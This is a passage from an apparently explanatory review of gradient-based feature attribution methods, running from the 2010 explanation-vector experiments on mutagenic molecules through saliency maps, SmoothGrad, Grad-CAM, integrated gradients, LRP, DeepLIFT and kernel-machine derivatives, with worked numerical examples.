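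The pictures also reveal less about the support vector machine than they seem to. A two's vector points from nearby twos to nearby eights, so it will look like the difference between the two digits. The machine labelled every training digit correctly, so the imitation learned from the original labels. Any other classifier without training errors would have produced the same pictures at the same kernel width, however it distinguished the digits. Labelling extra images with the machine could have revealed differences between classifiers, but the paper mentions no extra images in this experiment.

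### Mutagenic molecules

The third experiment comes from drug development, where a compound that causes mutations in DNA is usually unsuitable as a drug. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to the compound. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by 142 counts of chemical groups. They trained the Gaussian process on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.84, so a randomly chosen mutagenic compound had an 84% chance of getting a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one.

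They then computed the explanation vector of every test compound and compared the entries with published chemistry. In 2005 Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had listed toxicophores, groups that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, and detoxifying groups that counteract some of them. The 142 features included ten of the toxicophores (such as aromatic nitro groups, epoxides and azides) and five detoxifying groups (such as sulfonamides and carboxylic acids).

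Nine of the ten toxicophores had mainly positive entries, and all five detoxifying groups had mainly negative ones. Baehrens and colleagues also ranked all 142 features by their average gradient, with the most toxifying first. The nine toxicophores were near the top, with a reported mean rank of 19. The five detoxifying groups had a mean rank of 138, close to the lowest possible mean of 140. A random order would place five given features that low less than once in a million tries. The results held on ten further random splits of the data.

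The exception was the aromatic nitrosamine group, which ranked 81st. Very few compounds in the data contain it, and Baehrens and colleagues explain that too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

Baehrens et al. conclude that chemists could have discovered the toxicophores from the explanation vectors alone. That is plausible for the strongest trends. But with a mean rank of 19, several other groups could be ranked among the nine, and someone without the 2005 list would not know which groups were toxicophores.

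### The steroid exception

The ranking is a global summary because it averages local explanations over all test compounds. Finding compounds that break the general pattern is a better test of the local method. Baehrens and colleagues found such a case in steroids, a family of molecules with four fused carbon rings that includes many hormones and the starting points for many drugs.

An epoxide is a small ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, and it usually makes a molecule mutagenic. Among compounds that contain one, almost all non-steroids had a positive gradient for the epoxide count, while almost all steroids had a gradient just below zero. The model had therefore learned that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic, an exception chemists already knew from work by Glatt, Jung and Oesch in 1983. A global ranking of features does not show this exception, because it gives epoxides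 a single place near the top for all compounds.

To check that the difference was not an accident of looking at a small group, Baehrens and colleagues compared steroids with non-steroids and, as a control, randomly chosen compounds with the rest:

| Feature | Groups compared | p-value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxide | Steroids and non-steroids | 0.00 | 23.14 |
| Epoxide | Random compounds and the rest | 0.12 | 11.08 |
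| Aliphatic nitrosamine | Steroids and non-steroids | 0.00 | 12.51 |
| Aliphatic nitrosamine | Random compounds and the rest | 0.16 | 5.07 |

The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether two sets of gradients follow the same distribution, and the divergence measures how far apart the distributions are. Even the random groups have sizeable divergences, so the divergences mean little without these controls for comparison. The p-values separate the steroids more clearly.

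Aliphatic nitrosamines also seemed to have a weaker effect in steroids, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature. They describe the result as less clear than the one for epoxides and did not test it in a laboratory. It is best treated as a hypothesis, because an attribution can show which features a prediction depends on without showing that they cause the toxic effect, as *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* points out.

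### Strengths and gaps in the evidence

The mutagenicity experiment is the strongest of the three because the model was reasonably accurate, the comparison used a list from other researchers, and the steroid result shows something that a global method would miss. However, comparing the explanations with known chemistry tests the model and the explanations together. If a known toxicophore ranks low, the model may not have learned its effect, or the explanation may have misrepresented what the model learned. Baehrens and colleagues attribute the aromatic nitrosamine result to the model, which is reasonable given the scarce data, but the ranking alone can't rule out a fault in the explanation.

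Later work shows how much such agreement depends on the model. In *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) investigated why explanation methods often give inconsistent results for molecules. As they added wrong labels to the training data, the models became less accurate, the methods gradually agreed less with each other, and the highlighted features made less chemical sense. When accuracy was down to about 0.65, agreement fell much more sharply, a drop they call an "explainability cliff".

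Explanations can also agree with chemistry when the model predicts badly. In *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026) split molecules into fragments and checked whether the most influential fragment contained a group known to matter for binding to an enzyme. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. For the enzyme BACE, the top fragment contained such a group 1.5 times as often as expected by chance. For the enzyme PTR1, it did so 3.2 times as often, although none of the PTR1 models had a smaller squared error than a constant guess. The PTR1 figure is uncertain because there were only 25 test molecules, but a chemist who judged the models by their explanations would have wrongly preferred the PTR1 models.

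Another weakness of the 2010 experiment is that its features are counts of chemical groups, such as epoxides, which change only in whole steps, while a gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Baehrens and colleagues also normalized the features, which makes the steps for rare groups very large. Suppose 1% of compounds contain a certain group once and the rest lack it. The standard deviation of the count is then about 0.1, so adding one group moves the normalized feature by about 10 units. With a gradient of 0.1 per unit, the predicted rise in probability would be 1, which is possible only if the probability starts at 0.

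Baehrens and colleagues nevertheless write that adding toxicophores to the test compounds will increase the predicted probability of mutagenicity. They could have checked this by raising each toxicophore count by one and running the model again, but they report no such test. The positive gradients make the claim plausible but don't show that it holds when a whole toxicophore is added.

The paper also doesn't compare its explanations with those of any other method. A simple table of how often compounds with each group are mutagenic might have produced a similar ranking. The removal methods of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and of Štrumbelj and Kononenko were also available, and would have suited counts well because they don't rely on small changes. No chemist used the explanations to choose a better compound, which was the purpose Baehrens and colleagues had suggested.

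### Tests with known atoms

Many current models for chemistry are graph neural networks, which take a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Each layer updates the numbers representing each atom using those of its neighbours. An attribution for such a network gives each atom a score, usually by combining the scores of the atom's input features.

*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* scores each atom by adding its feature scores with their signs, while other studies add the absolute values. An atom with feature scores of +0.3 and −0.3 gets a total of 0 by the first method and 0.6 by the second. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner combined atom scores into fragment scores, and whether their results were better or worse than those of a network trained directly on fragments depended on similar choices.

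Testing these scores requires knowing which atoms are responsible for a prediction. One approach, used in the 2010 paper, relies on expert knowledge. For example, Walter et al. (2024), in *Interpreting neural network models for toxicity prediction by extracting learned chemical features*, compared explanations with the warnings for mutagenic groups in an expert system called Derek Nexus. But Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset* that laboratory results for mutagenicity may also depend on subtler factors than the known groups, so the responsible atoms are not certain.

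Proszewska and colleagues replaced laboratory results with labels that follow simple rules. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting a boron atom, finding an indole (a pair of fused rings) or deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. The most accurate type of network scored above 98% on five tasks and about 93% on the other two.

For molecules with the pattern, the score is the AUC for atoms, which is the chance that a randomly chosen atom in the pattern ranks above one outside it. The plain gradient scored 0.85 on average, where 0.5 is chance. For molecules without the pattern, a good explanation should give all atoms about equal weight, so the score is the share of molecules in which no atom stands out. The plain gradient scored only 0.51, which means it highlighted atoms in about half of these molecules.

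These highlights may describe the network accurately. Even if a molecule contains no boron, the output may be more sensitive to a change in one atom than in another, and the gradient correctly measures this difference. But a chemist who takes the highlighted atoms to be the reason for the negative answer would be misled.

Even when labels follow a rule, a trained network may use other clues. Proszewska and colleagues tested this by replacing the atoms that determined the label with carbon. On the boron task, the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 99.8% to 0, as expected if the network relied on boron. On a harder task with hundreds of patterns, it fell only from 94% to 40%, so the network may have relied partly on other atoms.

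In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, setting every weight by hand instead of training them. They tested the networks on millions of molecules and found no errors. If an explanation highlights the wrong atoms, the explanation method must therefore be at fault rather than the network.

Each network gives every atom a value u that is positive only if the atom completes the pattern. Matuszek and colleagues tried two ways of turning these values into an output. The maximum readout returns the largest u in the molecule. The capped readout combines all atoms so that the output never exceeds 1, and for a single atom it equals u up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Both versions make the same decisions, but their gradients are very different:

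| Method | Trained networks, pattern present | Trained networks, no pattern | Hand-built, maximum readout | Hand-built, capped readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.899 | 0.894 |

SubgraphX searches for an influential connected part of the molecule. The scores for the hand-built networks are AUCs for molecules that contain the pattern.

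The plain gradient falls to chance level with the capped readout because the output saturates at its cap of 1 whenever the pattern is present, making the gradient zero for every atom. With the maximum readout, the gradient is not zero, but it highlights only one copy of the pattern if a molecule contains two. Integrated gradients do well with the capped readout because their path starts from an input of zeros, where the output has not yet reached the cap.

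Integrated gradients can pick up gradients along the path that have nothing to do with the final decision. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the pattern scored higher than an amine group inside it, although removing the carbon would not have changed the output. Matuszek and colleagues then rebuilt a network that detects aldehyde groups, adding layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. The rebuilt network still detected the group correctly, but the share of molecules in which integrated gradients ranked all the right atoms first fell from 100% to 7.6%.

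Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods, because hand-built networks show that a failure can happen but not how often it happens in trained networks. Saturation could also have hidden a group's effect in the 2010 experiment. This is less of a concern for the steroid result, because the gradients for steroids and other compounds differed in sign as well as size. However, values just below zero are weak evidence of a protective effect.

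### Testing whole changes to a molecule

Chemists often want to know the effect of replacing one group with another. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) tests explanations on matched pairs, molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment. If the fragment is responsible for the difference between two predictions, most of the change in the atom scores should fall on it. The paper also compares the change in the fragment's score with the measured difference between the molecules. Unlike the 2010 experiment, this tests a whole replacement.

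Ji tested Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a single point to weight a network's internal values. It was fast, but its atom scores were far from adding up to the prediction. A plain gradient isn't designed to add up to the prediction either, so this result matters mainly to someone who wants to divide a prediction among atoms. Ji's own model passes this test by design because it computes its prediction as a sum of atom scores.

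Keeping the scores of the shared core constant was difficult for every property except one measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat. Ji attributes this to interactions between fragments, which separate atom scores cannot fully capture. Similarly, the effect of the epoxide in a steroid depends on the rest of the molecule.

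## How did the gradient become a family of attribution methods?

The classifiers in the 2010 experiments used at most 256 features. Within a few years, image recognition had moved to convolutional networks, which are deep neural networks that slide small filters over a picture. Their input may contain more than a hundred thousand pixel values. Backpropagation made gradients easy to compute for these networks, but the gradients were noisy and nearly vanished wherever the output was saturated. Each of the main later methods began as a fix for a particular defect.

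### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. Near a given image I₀, they approximate the score of class c by a linear function of the pixels:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

If an entry of the gradient w is large, whether positive or negative, slightly changing the corresponding pixel strongly affects the score. Each colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and the saliency map shows the largest of their absolute values. One backward pass produces the whole map.

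The paper has only one sentence on the 2010 proposal, which describes it as "a similar technique" applied to "Bayesian classification". That fits the Gaussian process example but is too narrow, since Baehrens and colleagues also explained a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. Unlike an explanation vector, the saliency map uses the class score instead of the probability and drops the sign, so it shows where the network is sensitive but not whether a pixel should become lighter or darker.

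Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) argue in *SmoothGrad* that dropping the gradient's sign makes sense for photographs. The gradient for "ball" is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright background, although both are evidence of a ball. The sign is informative for the handwritten digits in their data, because these are always white on black.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, although the network had been trained only on class labels. With five guesses allowed per image, the error was 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had also been trained on boxes. The result was only partly due to the maps, which supplied the starting points for a separate program that filled in the object by colour. This step was needed because the most salient pixels often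 cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

The maps also contain many scattered bright pixels with no obvious meaning. Two early methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, produced cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. A deconvolutional network instead passes the backward signal if that signal is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that both methods can miss features that count against a class because they discard negative signals.

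### Gradient times input

Another way to sharpen the maps is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proposed:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

The product of a feature's value and its derivative is a first-order estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature were zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model without a constant term, where the products add up to the output. Multiplying by the feature's value also removes the gradient's dependence on units, because a change of units that makes the derivative larger makes the value smaller by the same factor. But the product still depends on the scale's zero point, so a temperature gets a different attribution in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

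In images, a value of zero usually means black. Smilkov and colleagues note that even if a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball, because its pixels are zero. Some of the added sharpness may also come from the image rather than the network, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product of gradient and input even if the gradient has none.

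In the logistic example, where p = logistic(2a − b), the gradient at (3, 1) is (0.0133, −0.0066), so gradient times input is (0.040, −0.007). Setting a to zero lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.269, a drop of 0.724, but gradient times input gives an estimate of only 0.040. The estimate is too low because the logistic function is saturated at this point, and multiplying by the input does not correct for that.

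### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the noise in saliency maps comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the network still classified it correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

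M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad is similar to the window average that Baehrens and colleagues had suggested to counter mislabelled training cases, but it targets fluctuations that can occur without faulty data. Their average weights every point in a box equally, whereas SmoothGrad uses a normal distribution, which gives more weight to points near the original. Random sampling also makes the average practical for images, which have too many dimensions for an exact calculation.

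Averaging can also reduce saturation. Suppose both features in the logistic example range from −5 to 5, so that σ = 1 is 10% of the range. The averaged gradient at (3, 1) is (0.059, −0.029), more than four times as long as the plain one, because some samples land near the decision boundary, where the probability changes quickly. However, the averaged gradient no longer correctly describes the effect of a very small step from (3, 1).

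The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients, but they acknowledged that they had no correct maps for comparison. They also left open whether the sharper maps have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise to samples outside the valid range of inputs, such as pixels darker than black, and adapts the sampling to reduce that noise.

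### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients often look almost the same for different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" may highlight both animals. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found this with guided backpropagation and based their explanation on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. These patterns can be as specific as parts of an object, and the grids still show where the parts are.

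Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score y_c over all Z positions of each feature map Aᵏ, which gives the map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ).

Suppose one feature map has the value 2 at the cat's ears and a weight of 0.5 for the class "cat", while another has the value 3 at the dog's muzzle and a weight of −0.4 for the same class. The ears score 1. The muzzle would score −1.2, so the ReLU changes it to zero. Without the ReLU, the resulting maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

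Grad-CAM's calculation resembles gradient times input, applied to an inner layer with averaged gradients. The weights still come from gradients at a single point, so they can shrink when the score barely responds to the feature maps. The resulting map is also coarse: for VGG-16, a widely used network, it is a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the whole photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues restored the detail by multiplying this map by one from guided backpropagation.

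Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM's maps for VGG-16's top prediction had a localization error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. An earlier method, class activation mapping, reached 57.2%, but unlike Grad-CAM it requires a particular network design and retraining, and the redesigned network's classification error was 3 percentage points higher.

### Integrated gradients

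The most direct way to fix saturation is to collect gradients along a path to the input as well as at the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only feature and the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

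Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient along it:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

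In the logistic example with (0, 0) as the baseline, the log-odds 2a − b rise steadily from 0 to 5 along the line to (3, 1), and the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993. The average slope of the logistic function over this range is 0.493/5 = 0.0987. The attribution of a is therefore 3 × 2 × 0.0987 = 0.592, and that of b is 1 × (−1) × 0.0987 = −0.099. They add up to 0.493, the whole rise in probability, whereas the products from gradient times input add up to 0.033.

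This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for every input and baseline. It can also be used to check the computation, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With 20 points, the paper's formula gives attributions that add up to 0.463 in the logistic example, about 6% too little. With 100 points, they add up to 0.487. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

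They justify the method by conditions, or axioms, that an attribution should satisfy:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution (sensitivity).
- A feature that the function doesn't depend on receives zero.
- Two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions (implementation invariance).
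- The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions (linearity).
- The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs (completeness).
- Features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, receive equal attributions (symmetry).

The straight line is only one possible path, and the attributions depend on which path is used. Take the toy classifier p = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and the case (0.9, 0.2). Raising x₁ first leaves p at zero because x₂ is still zero, so x₂ gets the entire 0.18. Raising x₂ first gives the entire 0.18 to x₁, and the straight line gives 0.09 to each. Every such path satisfies the other axioms, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that only the straight line always respects symmetry.

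They borrowed much of this argument from economics, where the same mathematics is used to divide the cost of a project among its users. But they recognised that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, if features switch from their baseline values to their actual values instead of from unknown to known. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 3) has an output of 1. Integrated gradients attribute all of it to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value attributes 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

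*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. The paper proves, for each of four sets of axioms, that integrated gradients is the only method in a class of attribution methods that satisfies the set. The case for the method is therefore sound for someone who accepts one of these sets, but the axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

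The method has also helped to find faults in networks. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat atoms identically if they were of the same type and had the same numbers and types of bonds. The method also showed that a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer required had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

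### Choosing a baseline

Changing the baseline can change the size, the ranking and even the sign of the attributions. For the case (3, 1), where p is 0.993, integrated gradients give:

| Baseline (a, b) | p at the baseline | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.592 | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| (0, 2) | 0.119 | 0.749 | 0.125 | 0.874 |
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0 | 0.262 |
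| (3, 3) | 0.953 | 0 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

All four rows are correct. Setting b to 1 lowers the probability compared with b = 0 and raises it compared with b = 2. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, as with gradient times input, the pixels of a black ball get zero attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. An image of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the output requirement but leave traces of the microscope in the explanation. By contrast, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, want to explain a decision relative to maximum uncertainty,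 which is a probability of 0.5 when there are two classes. In the table, (0, 2) comes closest to Sundararajan and colleagues' recommendation and (0, 0) meets Bach, Binder and colleagues', and the two baselines give b opposite signs.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the average frequencies of the four bases, or shuffled copies of the sequence being explained. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, since it makes clear what question is being asked. But an average state of the atmosphere or ocean may never occur, and even a line between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones. A model has learned nothing about such states, so its gradients there may be meaningless.

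Instead of relying on a single baseline, expected gradients average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) explains. The average can hide disagreements between baselines. For example, the attributions of b average 0.013 over the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 2), so b looks almost irrelevant even though it matters in both comparisons.

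### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach and colleagues, including Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had already rejected the gradient at the input as an explanation of the output's value. They rejected it because a function's value at a point doesn't determine its slope there, and because the gradient may not point to a nearby part of the decision boundary.

They first considered taking the gradient at a point x₀ on the boundary and multiplying it by x − x₀. In the logistic example, the nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (1, 2), where the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The products are 1.00 for a and 0.25 for b. Their sum, 1.25, is far above the actual rise of 0.493 because the logistic function is steepest at the boundary. Another problem is that, for images, the nearest boundary point may look identical to the original.

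Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), doesn't need a second point. It starts with the output as the relevance of the last unit and passes this relevance back layer by layer, trying to keep the total constant. If unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the weighted sum zⱼ of unit j, it receives a matching share of that unit's relevance:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. A bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, may absorb part of the relevance. Another version of the rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, so the analyst can choose the weight of each.

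At (3, 1), a contributes 6 to the sum and b contributes −1, for a total of 5. The relevance of 0.993 therefore splits into 6/5 × 0.993 = 1.192 for a and −0.199 for b. Bach and colleagues measure the output from the decision boundary, so they subtract 0.5 from a probability. That leaves 0.493 to distribute, which gives 0.592 for a and −0.099 for b, the same result as integrated gradients.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, makes the baseline explicit. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records the difference at every unit. In the backward pass, its basic rule replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. This avoids zero slopes in flat regions and sudden jumps in the attribution. For a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input gives 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although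 the output there is only 0.1. DeepLIFT with baseline 0 gives 0.1.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LRP with the ε rule and DeepLIFT with its basic rule both amount to ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each activation function. If f is the activation function, z its input and z′ the value of z for the baseline, the methods compare as follows:

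| Method | Slope at each activation function | Multiplied by | Result at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | f′(z) | 1 | (0.013, −0.007) |
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x | (0.040, −0.007) |
| LRP, ε rule | f(z)/z | x | (1.192, −0.199) |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) | x − x′ | (0.592, −0.099) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | f′ at many points on the line | x − x′ | (0.592, −0.099) |

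In networks that use only ReLUs, f(z)/z equals the slope, so this form of LRP reduces to gradient times input. With the logistic function, f(z)/z can be very large near z = 0. At (0.51, 1), where z is 0.02 and the probability is 0.505, the attributions are about 25.8 and −25.3.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly here because the model has only one activation function. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients with one backward pass instead of dozens or hundreds. Ancona and colleagues found that the two usually gave very similar results, except in networks that multiply features together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness. A second DeepLIFT rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, comes closer to Shapley values and gives each feature 1/2 in the min(x₁, x₂) example.

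Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. In their example, one network computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and the other computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, which subtracts the 1 before combining x₁ and x₂. LRP has the same problem if biases receive no share of the relevance. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how the output depends on the features, because the difference comes only from how the function is implemented.

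### Two different questions

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output would change if the current input changed slightly, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT attribute the difference between the output and a baseline output to the input features. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, of x₁ and x₂ dollars, that will together be worth 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. They call the first kind of attribution local and the second global, although both concern a single case.

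Even for a linear model, therefore, the two questions can have opposite feature rankings. But all the methods for the second question agree on a linear model if the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that for non-linear models, none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features, because one number per feature can't describe all the interactions. In their tests, removing features one at a time best identified the few most important ones, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better for larger sets.

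The distinction also weakens some criticism of the 2010 method. Sundararajan and colleagues fault gradients for violating sensitivity, but that axiom compares the input with a baseline, and an explanation vector has no baseline. The gradient at (3, 1) is correct, since a small step there will hardly change the probability. The error arises only when someone takes the gradient to mean that *a* contributed little to the high probability.

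It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude from a zero attribution that changing a feature would have no effect. With baseline (1, 1), integrated gradients give b an attribution of zero at (3, 1), but raising b would still lower the probability. Neither kind of attribution directly shows that a must fall by 2.5 to change the class.

### Refinements from 2026

Integrated gradients remain the most widely used path method, according to Sarpong and Commey, and several papers from 2026 try to improve the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* builds up an image from its broad structure to its fine detail. It also reviews earlier alternatives to the straight-line path. Guided integrated gradients change the features with small gradients first, to avoid steep regions that add noise. Blur integrated gradients start from a blurred image and gradually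 sharpen it. Manifold methods use a generative model to keep every image along the path realistic.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) connects the choice of baselines to the weighting of gradients along a path, to get the benefit of many baselines without a separate calculation for each. When the baselines lie on the original line, one placed halfway along it uses only the second half of the gradients, so averaging over evenly spread baselines counts gradients near the input more often. In the logistic example, this gives attributions of (0.157, −0.026). They now sum to 0.131, the difference between the output and its average along the line. The attributions shrink because the extra weight falls on the saturated end.

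*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* replaces the points on the path with probability distributions. Its method, Reveal-IG, averages the model's response over a distribution of inputs, then integrates the change in that average as the distribution changes. Expected gradients also use a distribution, but they evaluate the model at one input at a time, compute the attributions, and then average them.

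*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) considers how to divide each small change in the output among the features. Integrated gradients divide it roughly in proportion to the derivatives, while an existing alternative, important direction gradient integration, uses their squares. In the logistic example the derivatives are always in the ratio 2 to −1, so the squares give feature a four fifths of the rise and feature b one fifth, or (0.395, 0.099). These also add up to 0.493, but b's attribution is now positive, although its increase from 0 to 1 lowered the probability. The paper looks for the best weights among those that are non-negative and add up to 1, but with any such weights, no feature can receive a negative attribution when the output rises at every step.

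## How is the idea applied to kernel machines, Gaussian processes and decision trees?

Gradient methods work directly on any model whose output changes smoothly with its features. Kernel machines and Gaussian processes usually meet this condition. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so researchers have had to replace the derivative with measures of larger changes.

### Kernel machines

Kernel machines such as support vector machines predict from a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), sometimes with an added constant. Only the kernel k depends on x, so the gradient is a weighted sum over the same training cases:

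∂f/∂xⱼ = Σ αᵢ ∂k(x, xᵢ)/∂xⱼ.

Johnson, Laparra and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Methods and their derivatives*, list the derivatives of the common kernels, including these:

| Kernel | k(x, y) | Derivative with respect to xⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·y | yⱼ |
| Polynomial | (γ x·y + c)ᵖ | γp yⱼ (γ x·y + c)ᵖ⁻¹ |
| Radial basis function | exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) | −2γ(xⱼ − yⱼ) k(x, y) |

The derivative of the linear kernel does not contain x, so a linear machine has the same gradient for every case. The other two kernels give a different gradient for each case.

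Suppose a kernel machine detects whether exactly one of two features is high, with 1 for high and −1 for low. It uses the kernel (x·y)² and four training cases. The positive cases (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have weight 1/8, and the negative cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have weight −1/8. The weighted sum of the kernel values simplifies to f(x) = −x₁x₂. At (1, −1), each positive case contributes 0.5 to the derivative for x₁ and the negative cases contribute nothing, so the derivative is 1. The full gradient is (1, −1) there and (−1, 1) at (−1, 1). Raising x₁ therefore increases f at the first point and decreases it at the second, although both points belong to the positive class.

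### Sensitivity maps in brain imaging

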